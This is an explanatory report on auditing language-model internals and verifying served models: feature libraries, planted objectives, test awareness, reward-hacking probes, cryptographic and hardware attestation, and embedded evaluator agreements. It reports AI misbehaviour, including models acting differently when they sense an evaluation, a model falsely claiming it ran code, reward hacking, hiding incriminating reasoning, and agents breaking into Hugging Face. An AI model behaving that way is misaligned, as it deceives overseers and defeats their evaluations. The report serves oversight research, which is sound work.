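Wu and Che's reference feature atlas is a library of features that researchers train and label once, on several models, and then reuse. It works as follows:

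1. Run the same text through a panel of four models. One encoder takes in the activations of all four and produces a single list $z$. Each model has its own decoder, which turns the list back into that model's activations.
2. Label the features.
3. Run the same text through a new model, and fit only a new decoder $D$, which predicts the new model's activations from the panel's list.
4. Subtract the prediction and train a second sparse autoencoder on the remainder, $r = h_{\text{new}} - Dz$.

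Suppose the new model's activation on a sentence is $3d + 2u$. Here $d$ is the model's direction for protests, a concept the panel models share, and $u$ is a direction for something none of the panel models represents. The decoder can reproduce $3d$, which leaves $2u$ for the second autoencoder. Wu and Che call this remainder the residual channel (the name doesn't refer to the residual stream).

They used five open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and built one library without Mistral 7B and another without Qwen2.5 7B. The table gives the share of the variation in each model's activations that the library failed to reproduce:

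| Model | When on the panel | When left off it |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 35% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53% | 73% |

Replacing Qwen's activations with the library's version also disturbed its next-token predictions about seven times as much when Qwen was off the panel as when it was on. Wu and Che conclude that the gap reflects which models are on the panel, not a general failure to fit Qwen. That explains why the missing share of the variation rose from 53% to 73%, but over half was missing even with Qwen on the panel. A feature in the missing part could therefore be one that the other models share and the library reproduces badly.

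### A check with planted objectives

To test the method on known objectives, Wu and Che trained three into both Mistral and Qwen: promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, arguing for Ptolemy's epicycles, and advocating the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They ranked the features in the remainder by how much more active each was when a model pursued its objective than when it answered harmless prompts. The top feature matched the planted objective in every run.

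The library was compared with two existing methods on Mistral. An ordinary sparse autoencoder placed its first relevant feature 12th on average, and a crosscoder, which trains one list of features on a pair of models, placed it 9th. Both needed training on 400 million tokens for each new model, whereas the library needed about 53,000 tokens and 360 transcripts. The leading features of all three methods distinguished the two kinds of answer about equally well, so the library's advantage is that it ranks relevant features higher and needs less data for each new model.

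Wu and Che already had prompts that brought out each objective every time, and anyone who read the answers would have noticed the mousse, so the test wasn't blind like the auditing games. The experiment shows that the method can find a direction for a known behaviour, which is still a useful step towards naming a mechanism.

To test the direction's causal effect, the researchers then combined the top six features and pushed the activations away from them at every step while the models wrote their answers. At a strength of 14, the models still expressed their objectives 58.8% of the time. The rate fell to 5% at a strength of 15 and to zero at 16. The same change had no effect when made only while the models processed the prompt, even at a strength of 64, which suggests that the direction matters during writing.

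The harmless prompts were a weak control because the models never expressed the objectives on them, even before the intervention. A rate that stayed at zero therefore can't show whether the intervention damaged the models in other ways. Wu and Che acknowledge that the intervention can make answers generic, and they present it as a diagnostic test, not a polished remedy. An auditor would also want to see the effect of random directions of the same size.

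In a separate test, pushing the models towards ten labelled features from the library that were linked to refusal raised the share of harmful requests refused from 28% to 58% for Mistral and from 74% to 98% for Qwen. Neither model refused any of 100 harmless requests. Features that Wu and Che had found in other models thus helped to control a model that was not used to build the library.

### Political framing in Qwen

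Wu and Che examined a behaviour they had not planted. They compared 96 transcripts on political topics with 96 on neutral ones and looked for features that were more active on the political ones. The features the two models shared covered demonstrations, surveillance, and similar subjects. The other features differed between the models, and Qwen's included a cluster about emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, disputed elections, and law-and-order arguments that give individual rights less weight.

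Wu and Che tested whether this cluster affects what Qwen writes. They collected 20 prompts for each of two measures and generated 50 answers per prompt. They then pushed the activations away from the cluster, as before:

| Measure | Before | At the strongest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that decline to engage with a sensitive political topic | 100% | 64% |
| Answers on social issues that argue from law and order, not individual rights | 100% | 42% |

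Answers to 100 prompts about mathematics, code, recipes and the weather barely changed. This is evidence that the direction influences political answers without damaging the model's general performance, which a probe could not show.

This result is weaker evidence that Qwen has a mechanism for this political framing. Both measures started at 100%, so any disturbance to political text could only lower them, and a control on recipes wouldn't show whether the intervention had affected a specific mechanism or political text in general. Wu and Che looked for political prompts on which Qwen was initially neutral and found none. An automated rubric scored the answers, and no human checked the scores. The 1,000 answers came from only 20 prompts, so they are much weaker evidence about new prompts than 1,000 answers to different prompts would be. Even success on all 20 prompts wouldn't be enough to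 certify a rate above 90%, which requires 29 successes in a row.

Wu and Che call the finding panel-relative, meaning that it describes Qwen in comparison with four particular models, all of which they say had Western training. If the panel had included models trained more like Qwen, the library might have absorbed the same features, and they would no longer have stood out. A bias that every panel model shares would also look normal. An auditor can therefore use the method to find where a model is unusual, but not to show that the unusual part is harmful or that the common part is safe.

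Other researchers can repeat most of this work because the weights of all five models are public. They can request the political prompts, which Wu and Che withheld partly to protect collaborators with ties to countries where the topics are sensitive.

### Test awareness in Anthropic's models

For closed models, the main source is the system card, a report that a developer publishes with a new model. Several of Anthropic's recent cards describe using the model's internals to study whether it treats an evaluation as a test. If it does, its good behaviour in the evaluation may not carry over to ordinary use.

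The newest results are for Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which has stronger safeguards. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts from Anthropic's behavioural audit, and a judge model scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings link an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

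The score is defined causally, but the evidence for it is a judge's interpretation of what an investigator read. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changes behaviour. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell how far to discount the audit.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports readings from a natural language autoencoder, which takes the activation at one token and describes it in words. In one case, a simulated user had become heavily dependent on the model over many months, and the model kept directing the user to friends and a therapist. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, yet the descriptions included "reward-model scoring example". In another case, the model reported that its new strategy for a browser game "wins decisively" in test runs, although it had no tool for running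 code. The descriptions in that case included "never actually ran it in the session".

Anthropic calls the second case fabrication awareness. The reading suggests that the activations represented the fact that no run had taken place, but it doesn't show that the model used this information when it wrote the false report.

Anthropic applied the method to transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so the cases don't show how common these patterns are. All the activations came from an early snapshot of the model, not the released version. The investigator was based on Claude, though people reviewed the groups of findings. Anthropic saw no sign of significant misalignment in those groups.

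Other cards contain similar findings. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that interpretability analyses of Mythos 5 indicated that the model was aware its reckless actions were transgressive while it took them. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish evaluations from real use, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

### Suppressing the representation

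A direct test is to suppress a model's internal representation of being tested and run the evaluation again. Anthropic did this for its April 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview, and the model behaved slightly worse. When Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.7, deception increased by more than it had in earlier models.

These are the most useful findings about closed models here, because they come from interventions. They suggest that some of the good behaviour in the evaluations depended on the model treating them as tests. But the interventions may have just disrupted the model, so an auditor would again want a comparison with random directions of the same size and a test of some unrelated ability.

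An outside auditor can't repeat the suppression without access to the activations. At minimum, the auditor would need a remote service that applies the change and returns the transcripts, as well as the direction, layer, strength and prompts that Anthropic used. It would be better for the auditor to choose the control directions and some new prompts, so that the developer couldn't select favourable ones.

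An outsider can change the prompt. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, which the model took in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

This is a causal result about behaviour, found by someone independent of the developer. It fits the increase in test awareness that Anthropic measured, but doesn't show that the same representation is responsible. The added line might also work as a hint that cheating is unwelcome. peralice describes the work as very tentative, since it took a couple of days and tested a single change to the prompt.

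### Test awareness in OpenAI's models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures test awareness from the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past use and had Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, redo the final step of each. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of these runs, and Sol's in 2.8%. Astra also received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. The reduction was about 57% on tasks where neither model's reasoning showed such awareness, so the awareness the models wrote down doesn't explain Astra's better record.

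Awareness that Astra did not write down might still explain part of it. OpenAI found that Astra can control its chain of thought better than Sol can, and is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI states that its judgements about whether such reasoning influenced an action do not establish causation. It is investigating activation-based methods as an alternative.

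Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested a nearly final version of Astra for deception and sabotage. The model's writing showed signs that it knew it was being tested in 41.1% of samples at one level of reasoning effort and 50.6% at a higher one. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. Apollo's finding is more independent than Anthropic's readings, but it is based on what the model wrote and doesn't identify the components that produced it.

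### A readable signal of reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task without doing what the task's designers wanted, for example by finding the answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts by three leading open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three common benchmarks for agents. These rates include behavior short of outright cheating, since the forms described range from copying a remembered solution to reasoning about hidden tests.

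Goodfire looked for an internal signal much as Arditi and colleagues had looked for refusal, but used simple artificial examples of code. To check what the resulting direction represented, it searched ordinary internet text for the passages that activated it most. One described manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during a speed test. Another described a program that turned aerial photographs into street maps and hid information in the maps for later use.

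Neither passage resembles the code that produced the direction, so this is a good check, and it supports the idea that the direction represents something general about gaming a measure. Goodfire also built probes to detect reward hacking. It reports that the probes catch cases that chain-of-thought monitors miss and generalize well beyond their training data.

Showing that the signal also causes cheating would require suppressing it and finding that the model cheats less while its honest work stays as good as before. A readable signal is not enough to support the title's claim that models "know".

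An auditor who wants to use such a probe should also measure how often it flags honest attempts, which matters more than its overall accuracy. If 96% of attempts involve reward hacking, a detector that flags everything is right 96% of the time. The auditor should use tasks that Goodfire did not choose, because Goodfire sells interpretability tools and so has an interest in the result. The three models are open, so others can check it independently.

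### From a behaviour to training examples

Goodfire has also traced a behaviour back to the training data that produced it. Ai2, the research institute that develops the OLMo models, described the work in September 2026. One stage of OLMo-3's training used pairs of answers, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. This stage improved the model's general abilities but also made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, such as a request for dangerous instructions presented as part of a story.

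Goodfire traced part of the change to pairs in which the preferred answer encouraged the model to comply and the rejected one discouraged it from answering. Its method predicts which behaviours a set of pairs will strengthen before full training. The method also showed that the model had become more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish, a change that nobody would have thought to test for.

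An auditor with only the finished weights couldn't have done this. Goodfire needed the individual pairs, the checkpoints from before and after that stage, and the training recipe, all of which Ai2 publishes. With these, the researchers could change the data, retrain from a late checkpoint, and compare the result with the official model. An auditor would need this kind of retraining to support a claim about why a model behaves as it does.

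The result identifies what in training caused the behaviour, but not which component of the model is responsible. The pairs may have weakened the direction that controls refusal, changed what activates it, or created a separate path to compliance. An auditor could distinguish these possibilities by measuring and erasing the direction in checkpoints from before and after that training. Together, the two kinds of evidence would support the claim that these examples changed a specific component, which in turn changed the behaviour.

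### How close these findings come to a certificate

The table compares the main findings by the kind of evidence and by what someone outside the original team could repeat:

| Finding | Investigator | Evidence | What an outsider can repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted objectives in Mistral and Qwen | Independent researchers | Intervention, with a known answer | The whole experiment |
| Political framing in Qwen | Independent researchers | Intervention, without a known answer | The whole experiment, with the prompts on request |
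| Test awareness in Mythos 5.2 | The developer | Readings of activations | Only tests that change the prompt |
| Effect of suppressing test awareness in Mythos Preview | The developer | Intervention | Nothing without access to activations |
| Reward-hacking signal in three open models | A company that sells such tools | Readings of activations | A test on the same models |
| Weaker refusals in OLMo-3 | The same company, with the developer's public data | Changes to the training data | The training and the comparison |

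No outside auditor in these cases certified a named mechanism, at a stated error level, in a closed model that the public uses. The refusal certificates of He and colleagues come closer in that they rest on interventions with a fixed error level, but they cover small open models.

Test awareness would be a sensible first candidate for a closed model, because Anthropic can already suppress the representation and measure the effect. The auditor would have to specify the direction, the prompts and the size of the effect in advance, then run the trials on the released version, not an early snapshot.

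## Whether the audited model is the one users get

A certificate about a mechanism covers the weights the auditor tested, but users get answers from a larger system that the provider can change at any time. The provider may fine-tune the model, store its weights with fewer bits to save money, send some requests to a cheaper model, rewrite the system prompt, or add a filter that blocks certain answers.

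Even a small change can make a certificate false. Suppose an auditor certifies that erasing a direction stops more than 90% of refusals, and the true rate in the audited model is 95%. If the provider later sends 10% of requests to a second model in which erasing that direction does nothing, the rate across the service falls to 0.9 × 95%, or 85.5%.

Providers also make mistakes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) describes a comparison of companies that served the open model Kimi K2, in which some companies' versions were only 61% to 72% similar to a reference version in their tool use. It also describes a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks. The bug stopped the most likely tokens from being chosen and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English prompts.

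### Mechanisms after fine-tuning

In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. After three passes over the data, the average margin for the right name rose from about 3.5 to 11.6. The existing heads had the same effects more strongly, and other heads began to contribute, including a backup head that became a main copying head. After such a change, a claim that certain heads are sufficient for the task might well still be true, but a claim that no other heads contribute might not.

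The researchers also trained the model on sentences that ended with a random name. After three passes through this data, the main copying heads no longer copied the correct name. But on one example prompt, the correct name, "Mary", still had the highest score (21.7, against 21.4 for "Elizabeth"), so an auditor who looked only at the top answer would have missed the change. Further training on correct sentences restored the original mechanism.

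GPT-2 small was already good at this task. By contrast, in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) chose mathematical tasks that their models did badly before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning left most of the circuits' components in place, but the connections changed at two to three times the rate of the components. Some of that change may be noise, because the researchers found the circuits with a gradient-based search, which can be unstable.

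In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model. The direction that separates harmful from harmless requests had turned by 17° to 35° in the successors, but the probes' scores changed by only −0.011 to +0.027, on a scale where guessing gets 0.5. This is less surprising given that a direction that turns by 30° still has 87% of its length along the old one.

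Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found much more damage. Duan trained probes on two chat models, updated the models in up to 12 ways, and counted how often a probe's score fell by at least 0.05:

| Update | Tests with a large drop |
|---|---|
| Rounding the weights to fewer bits | 1.9% |
| Fine-tuning with a small add-on to the weights | 43.3% |
| The same, on a model already rounded to four bits | 53.8% |

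The frequency of large drops also varied with the probe's subject. Across all updates, they occurred in 57% of tests for private information and 36% for harmful requests, but only 8% for a probe trained on XSTest, the set of prompts that Tsatsos also used. The two studies largely agree where they overlap, but Tsatsos's result may not extend to other subjects. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, which suggests the information was still there but had moved.

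A probe can still work after the mechanism has changed. Tsatsos cites research in which some training methods gave a model a distinct refusal mechanism, and a probe for harmful requests could easily miss such a change.

### Mechanisms after compression

Quantization, which rounds a model's weights to fewer bits, did little harm to Duan's probes but more to the features of a sparse autoencoder. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026), Duan quantized Gemma 2 2B and read its activations with the same autoencoder before and after. A feature survived if its activity before and after quantization had a correlation above 0.9 on the same text. The perplexity in the title is a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

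| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Features that survived |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% |

When compressed to seven bits, the model predicted text better than before, although almost a fifth of its features had changed noticeably. Good benchmark results after compression are therefore weak evidence that the internals are the same. At six bits, 92% of the features with the highest peak activity survived, compared with 5% of those with the lowest. This might explain why probes, which can rely on strong signals, were less affected by compression.

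Duan used the simplest kind of rounding, and commercial methods round more carefully. Some coarser measurements are also more reassuring. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that the source position of the refusal direction moved in some models after pruning, which removes weights, but not after quantization. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) reports that the number of inactive neurons stayed about the same at four and eight bits.

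None of these results replaces a causal test on the compressed model. A refusal certificate takes so few trials that repeating the test on the served version would usually be easier than arguing that the old result still applies.

### Comparing outputs

The cheapest way to check the served model is to compare its answers with those of the audited one. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this in four steps:

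1. Choose a set of prompts, such as 25 passages from Wikipedia for the model to continue.
2. Collect about ten answers per prompt from the reference weights and ten from the service, with the same settings.
3. For pairs of answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which both have the same token. Average this count within each group ($A_{\text{ref}}$ and $A_{\text{served}}$) and between the groups ($A_{\text{between}}$).
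4. Calculate the distance between the groups, and check how often a random reshuffling of the answers gives a distance at least as large.

The distance is

$$d = A_{\text{ref}} + A_{\text{served}} - 2A_{\text{between}}.$$

If answers agree at 12 positions on average within each group but at only 9 between the groups, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. For identical models, the distance should be close to zero.

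With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test detected a typical change about three-quarters of the time (median power 77.4%). It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass over 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test used Wikipedia. In summer 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, for less than a dollar per service.

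The test needs reference answers from the audited model. For a closed model, the auditor would have to collect them during the audit, while the developer is running the audited weights. Comparing the service's current answers with its earlier ones can reveal a change, but it can't show whether the service was running the audited model to begin with.

A difference may also have an innocent cause, such as a new default system prompt. *API-TAIL* (2026) distinguishes innocent changes in settings, which mostly shift all the answers, from a provider sending a few requests to a cheaper model, which produces a few very unusual answers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that token probabilities, which some services return, can reveal a single step of fine-tuning.

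An auditor with a trusted copy of the model can run a stricter check. A model chooses each token partly at random, using a starting number called a seed. Karvonen and colleagues rerun the model with the same seed and find that more than 98% of tokens match exactly. From the few mismatches, an auditor can detect four-bit rounding almost perfectly using 300 tokens. If the provider also sends a compressed fingerprint of the model's activations, two tokens are enough. But the fingerprint shows only that the model would have these activations on this text, so a dishonest provider could produce the text some other way and then run the right model over it.

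Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, identify a model by a secret pattern in its word choice. Before deployment, the auditor trains a small add-on that makes the model favour certain words when it summarises its reasoning. The auditor can later test a summary for those words without seeing the model. The test identifies which model wrote the summary, but a different model may have written the answer.

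### Commitments and spot checks

A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. The provider publishes a short code calculated from the weights, which reveals nothing about them but can't feasibly be matched to any other weights later. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, combine commitments with random checks:

1. The provider commits to the full-precision version of its model.
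2. With every answer, it also commits to the scores from which it chose the tokens.
3. The auditor sends requests that look like any user's, and reveals its identity only after it has the answer.
4. The provider then proves how far the scores were from those of the committed model on the same tokens.

Small differences are normal because chips round numbers differently, but a smaller model or lower precision produces many more large differences. Suppose a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the check catches 1% of the false answers. Each audited request has a 0.1% chance of exposing the provider, and auditing 3,000 requests raises that chance to 95%, since $0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$. Because so few requests need a proof, the system slowed ordinary service by 1% or less, although each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as generating the answer.

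The guarantee depends on the provider cheating to save money, and therefore cheating often. If it switched models on one request in a million, 3,000 checks would have only a 0.3% chance of including at least one such request. Guo and colleagues tested the method only against smaller models and lower precision. They didn't test it against a fine-tuned model of the same size, which costs as much to run but may contain a different mechanism. Although they present the method as an alternative to trusted hardware, their prototype produced its proofs inside a secure processor.

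### Secure hardware

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use secure hardware for both the audit and the service. Their system runs in a secure enclave that can sign a statement about the software it is running:

1. The enclave starts from published software and signs a fingerprint of it, which both sides check.
2. The developer uploads the encrypted weights, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test code and data.
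3. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement that links the weights, the code and the data to the result. The statement goes into a public log.
4. To answer users, an enclave loads the weights only if their fingerprint matches the log. It signs each answer, so a user can confirm that it came from the audited model.

The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B, rounded to four bits, on a CPU. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the unrounded model on a GPU, and cost about 48 times as much per token. Trask and colleagues' test of Gemini showed that newer hardware is far cheaper to use.

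Everyone involved has to trust the hardware maker. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves, so the system must be able to revoke statements from a vulnerable version.

The enclave can also sign a statement that a rounded model was made from a particular original. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could then serve the original and treat the audit of the rounded model as a valid approximation. That may be reasonable for a benchmark score, but Duan's results make it a poor assumption for a mechanism, because confirming that the rounded model came from the original doesn't establish that the two have the same internal features.

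### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, explain how this works for AI models. The provider rewrites the model as a long series of additions and multiplications, $C$, and proves that it knows weights $w$ for which

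$$C(x, w) = y,$$

where $x$ is the public input and $y$ the public output. Lookup tables handle the steps that aren't additions or multiplications. If the provider has committed to the weights, the proof can also show that $w$ is the committed set.

This removes the need to trust a hardware maker, but it is very slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that took 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model, and an earlier one that took 803 seconds per run for a 13-billion-parameter model. At 803 seconds per run, a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days. Scaramuzza and colleagues therefore recommend full proofs for occasional audits, not for every request.

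A certificate might need few enough runs to make this practical. At 803 seconds per run, the proofs for 120 single-run trials would take about 27 hours. Erasing a direction also adds only multiplications and additions, which these proofs handle most easily. But a trial would take several times as long if the model had to generate several words before the auditor could recognise a refusal.

### When a valid proof misleads

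A correct proof can still mislead users. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examines systems that certify a model's accuracy, fairness or privacy without revealing the model. Many of these systems prove such properties only on one fixed set of test data. A provider who knows those data in advance can prepare a model that behaves well on them and badly elsewhere. One model passed with over 99% accuracy on the test data but scored below 30% on new data of the same kind.

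Six of the nine published cryptographic audit systems reviewed were at least partly vulnerable to cheating, some because they allow audits on public datasets. The cryptography works as intended, but the systems are vulnerable because they assume that the test data are independent of the model. Statistical comparisons of the training and test data failed to expose the cheating. Most of the experiments used decision trees, and the results for neural networks are preliminary.

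The proposed repair changes the order of events. The provider first commits to the model, the auditor then draws new test data at random, and only then does the provider prove the result. For an accuracy audit with $n$ test examples and a margin of $\delta$, the chance of wrongly passing a bad model is at most about

$$2e^{-2n\delta^2}.$$

With 10,000 examples and a margin of 2 percentage points, the chance that the guarantee fails is less than 0.1%. The guarantee allows for twice the margin, so if the auditor wants an error rate of at most 5%, a model that passes could still have a true rate of up to 9%.

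In audits of mechanisms, the developer should also commit to the weights and register the components before the auditor draws the prompts, the replacement activations and the random controls. A developer who knew the harmful requests in advance could perhaps train a model in which erasing a direction stops refusals only on those requests. This order is harder to apply to claims about training, because the developer chooses the training data.

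### Audits made of interventions

In *From Models to Services*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) define service integrity as the served model's outputs staying close to those of the model the customer paid for, and the bill being correct. A certificate about a mechanism needs more than this, because comparing outputs can show that the model has changed, but not that the mechanism is still there. Matching weights are much better evidence that it is, provided the software around them is also the same.

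The audit may need different software from the software that serves users, because commercial serving software is built for speed and may have no way to overwrite an activation. Small numerical differences between the two could change the outcome of some trials, which matters most when the success rate is close to the threshold. The auditor can check for this by running ordinary prompts through both systems and comparing the results.

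The signed statement also has to cover more than it would for a benchmark. It should link the result to the weights, the components, the replacement activations, the layers and tokens, and the code that made the change. If the claim is about the product, the statement should also include the system prompt, the filters and the rule for choosing between models.

None of these projects has shown, for a large model in public use, that the audited model is the one users get. Each demonstrated a useful part of the system, but none ran a causal test on a model component and linked the result to the answers users receive.

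Users can't build such a system themselves. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 50 defences and found that customers could not adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider without the provider's help.

### When a certificate should lapse

Duan recommends that fine-tuning should trigger a new check of any probe by default. The same rule makes sense for a certificate about a mechanism, and other events call for narrower responses:

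| Event | What lapses | What the auditor should do |
|---|---|---|
| The provider fine-tunes the model, even with a small add-on | The certificate, for the new version | Repeat the interventions on the new weights |
| The provider rounds the weights to fewer bits | The certificate, for the rounded version | Repeat the interventions on the rounded weights |
| The provider changes the system prompt, filters or routing | Claims about the product, but not claims about the weights alone | Repeat the test with the new set-up |
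| An output comparison finds an unexplained difference | The link between the audited and served models | Suspend the certificate until the provider explains the change |
| Someone breaks the secure hardware | The link, if it depends on that hardware | Check the weights again on a repaired system |
| The test prompts become public | Nothing, for weights the provider has already committed to | Draw new prompts for the next version |

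A certificate should also have a fixed end date, because an output comparison can miss a change to the model. How long it should last depends on how often the provider updates the model and how strong the link is between the audited model and the deployed one. A certificate that relies on occasional output comparisons should expire sooner than one that relies on an enclave to check the weights before serving them.

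Frequent renewal increases the chance of a false certificate. If a developer updates its model every week and the auditor uses a 5% error level each time, a claim that is false all year could get two or three certificates on average. Setting the level at 0.1% keeps the chance of any false certificate in the year at about 5%, but requires about 2.3 times as many trials for each renewal.

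## The access auditors have by contract and by law

Testing a mechanism in a closed model requires the developer's consent or a law that compels access. Until autumn 2026, developers who consented usually let auditors send prompts and read the answers, and sometimes the model's written reasoning. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI offers outside evaluators this reasoning when they need it to assess deception, sandbagging or awareness of being tested. Apollo Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had been using it since GPT-5. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

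Reasoning traces can change how an evaluator interprets a result. In one of Apollo's tests, the context suggested that a high score might block GPT-5.5's release or lead its developers to remove some of its abilities. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, but this is less reassuring because in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs of treating the task as a possible alignment test, compared with none in the control condition.

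The playbook covers claims about what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, and how it compares with other models, but it has no category for claims about internal mechanisms.

Pressure for deeper access grew after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, during a test, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It calls for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with the same access as its employees. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised something close to this.

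### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and the nonprofit research lab Transluce. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo is studying whether models try to subvert their own alignment and controls or those of their successors. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI will provide selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, records of training interventions, and the tools and compute for independent tests in the first stage. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not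 simply because a finding is unfavourable.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned during a mechanism audit that the served model's weights were rounded to fewer bits than the audited model's, the auditor would need OpenAI's confirmation or separate evidence, such as an output comparison, before reporting it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

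METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. It can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run, and it sets its own priorities within the agreed limits. The two organisations have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring systems.

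Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms of access. For six weeks from early December, Transluce will review how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read raw chains of thought. They can request more access, but OpenAI can decline, and Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI declined. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers compute costs and supplies devices and desks.

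Goodfire is the only one of the four that OpenAI describes as analysing model internals. Its interpretability researchers will help monitor and debug training runs. They will publish findings as the work progresses, but their main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. An auditor's report, by contrast, normally serves people outside the company.

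The table compares these agreements with Anthropic's arrangement with METR:

| Assessor | Subject | Most relevant access | Main limit on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, at OpenAI | Subversion of alignment and controls | Checkpoints, training data, tools for its own tests | Redaction, and confirmation of what employees say |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals | Redaction |
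| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Checkpoints, transcripts, monitoring records | Redaction |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Quality of internal alignment evaluations | A few models, with raw chains of thought | Redaction, and nothing on internal-only models |
| METR, at Anthropic | Risk from the company's models and practices | Similar to an employee's | Narrow redactions |

Transluce's ban on publishing results about internal-only models would matter less for an audit of a deployed model, which is already in public use. But it would prevent an auditor from publishing a comparison with an unreleased checkpoint, and that comparison might be the best evidence of when a mechanism appeared.

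Critics object that these terms fall well short of what OpenAI promised. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

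OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, described the access as deep and focused on the tools and models that matter most for safety claims.

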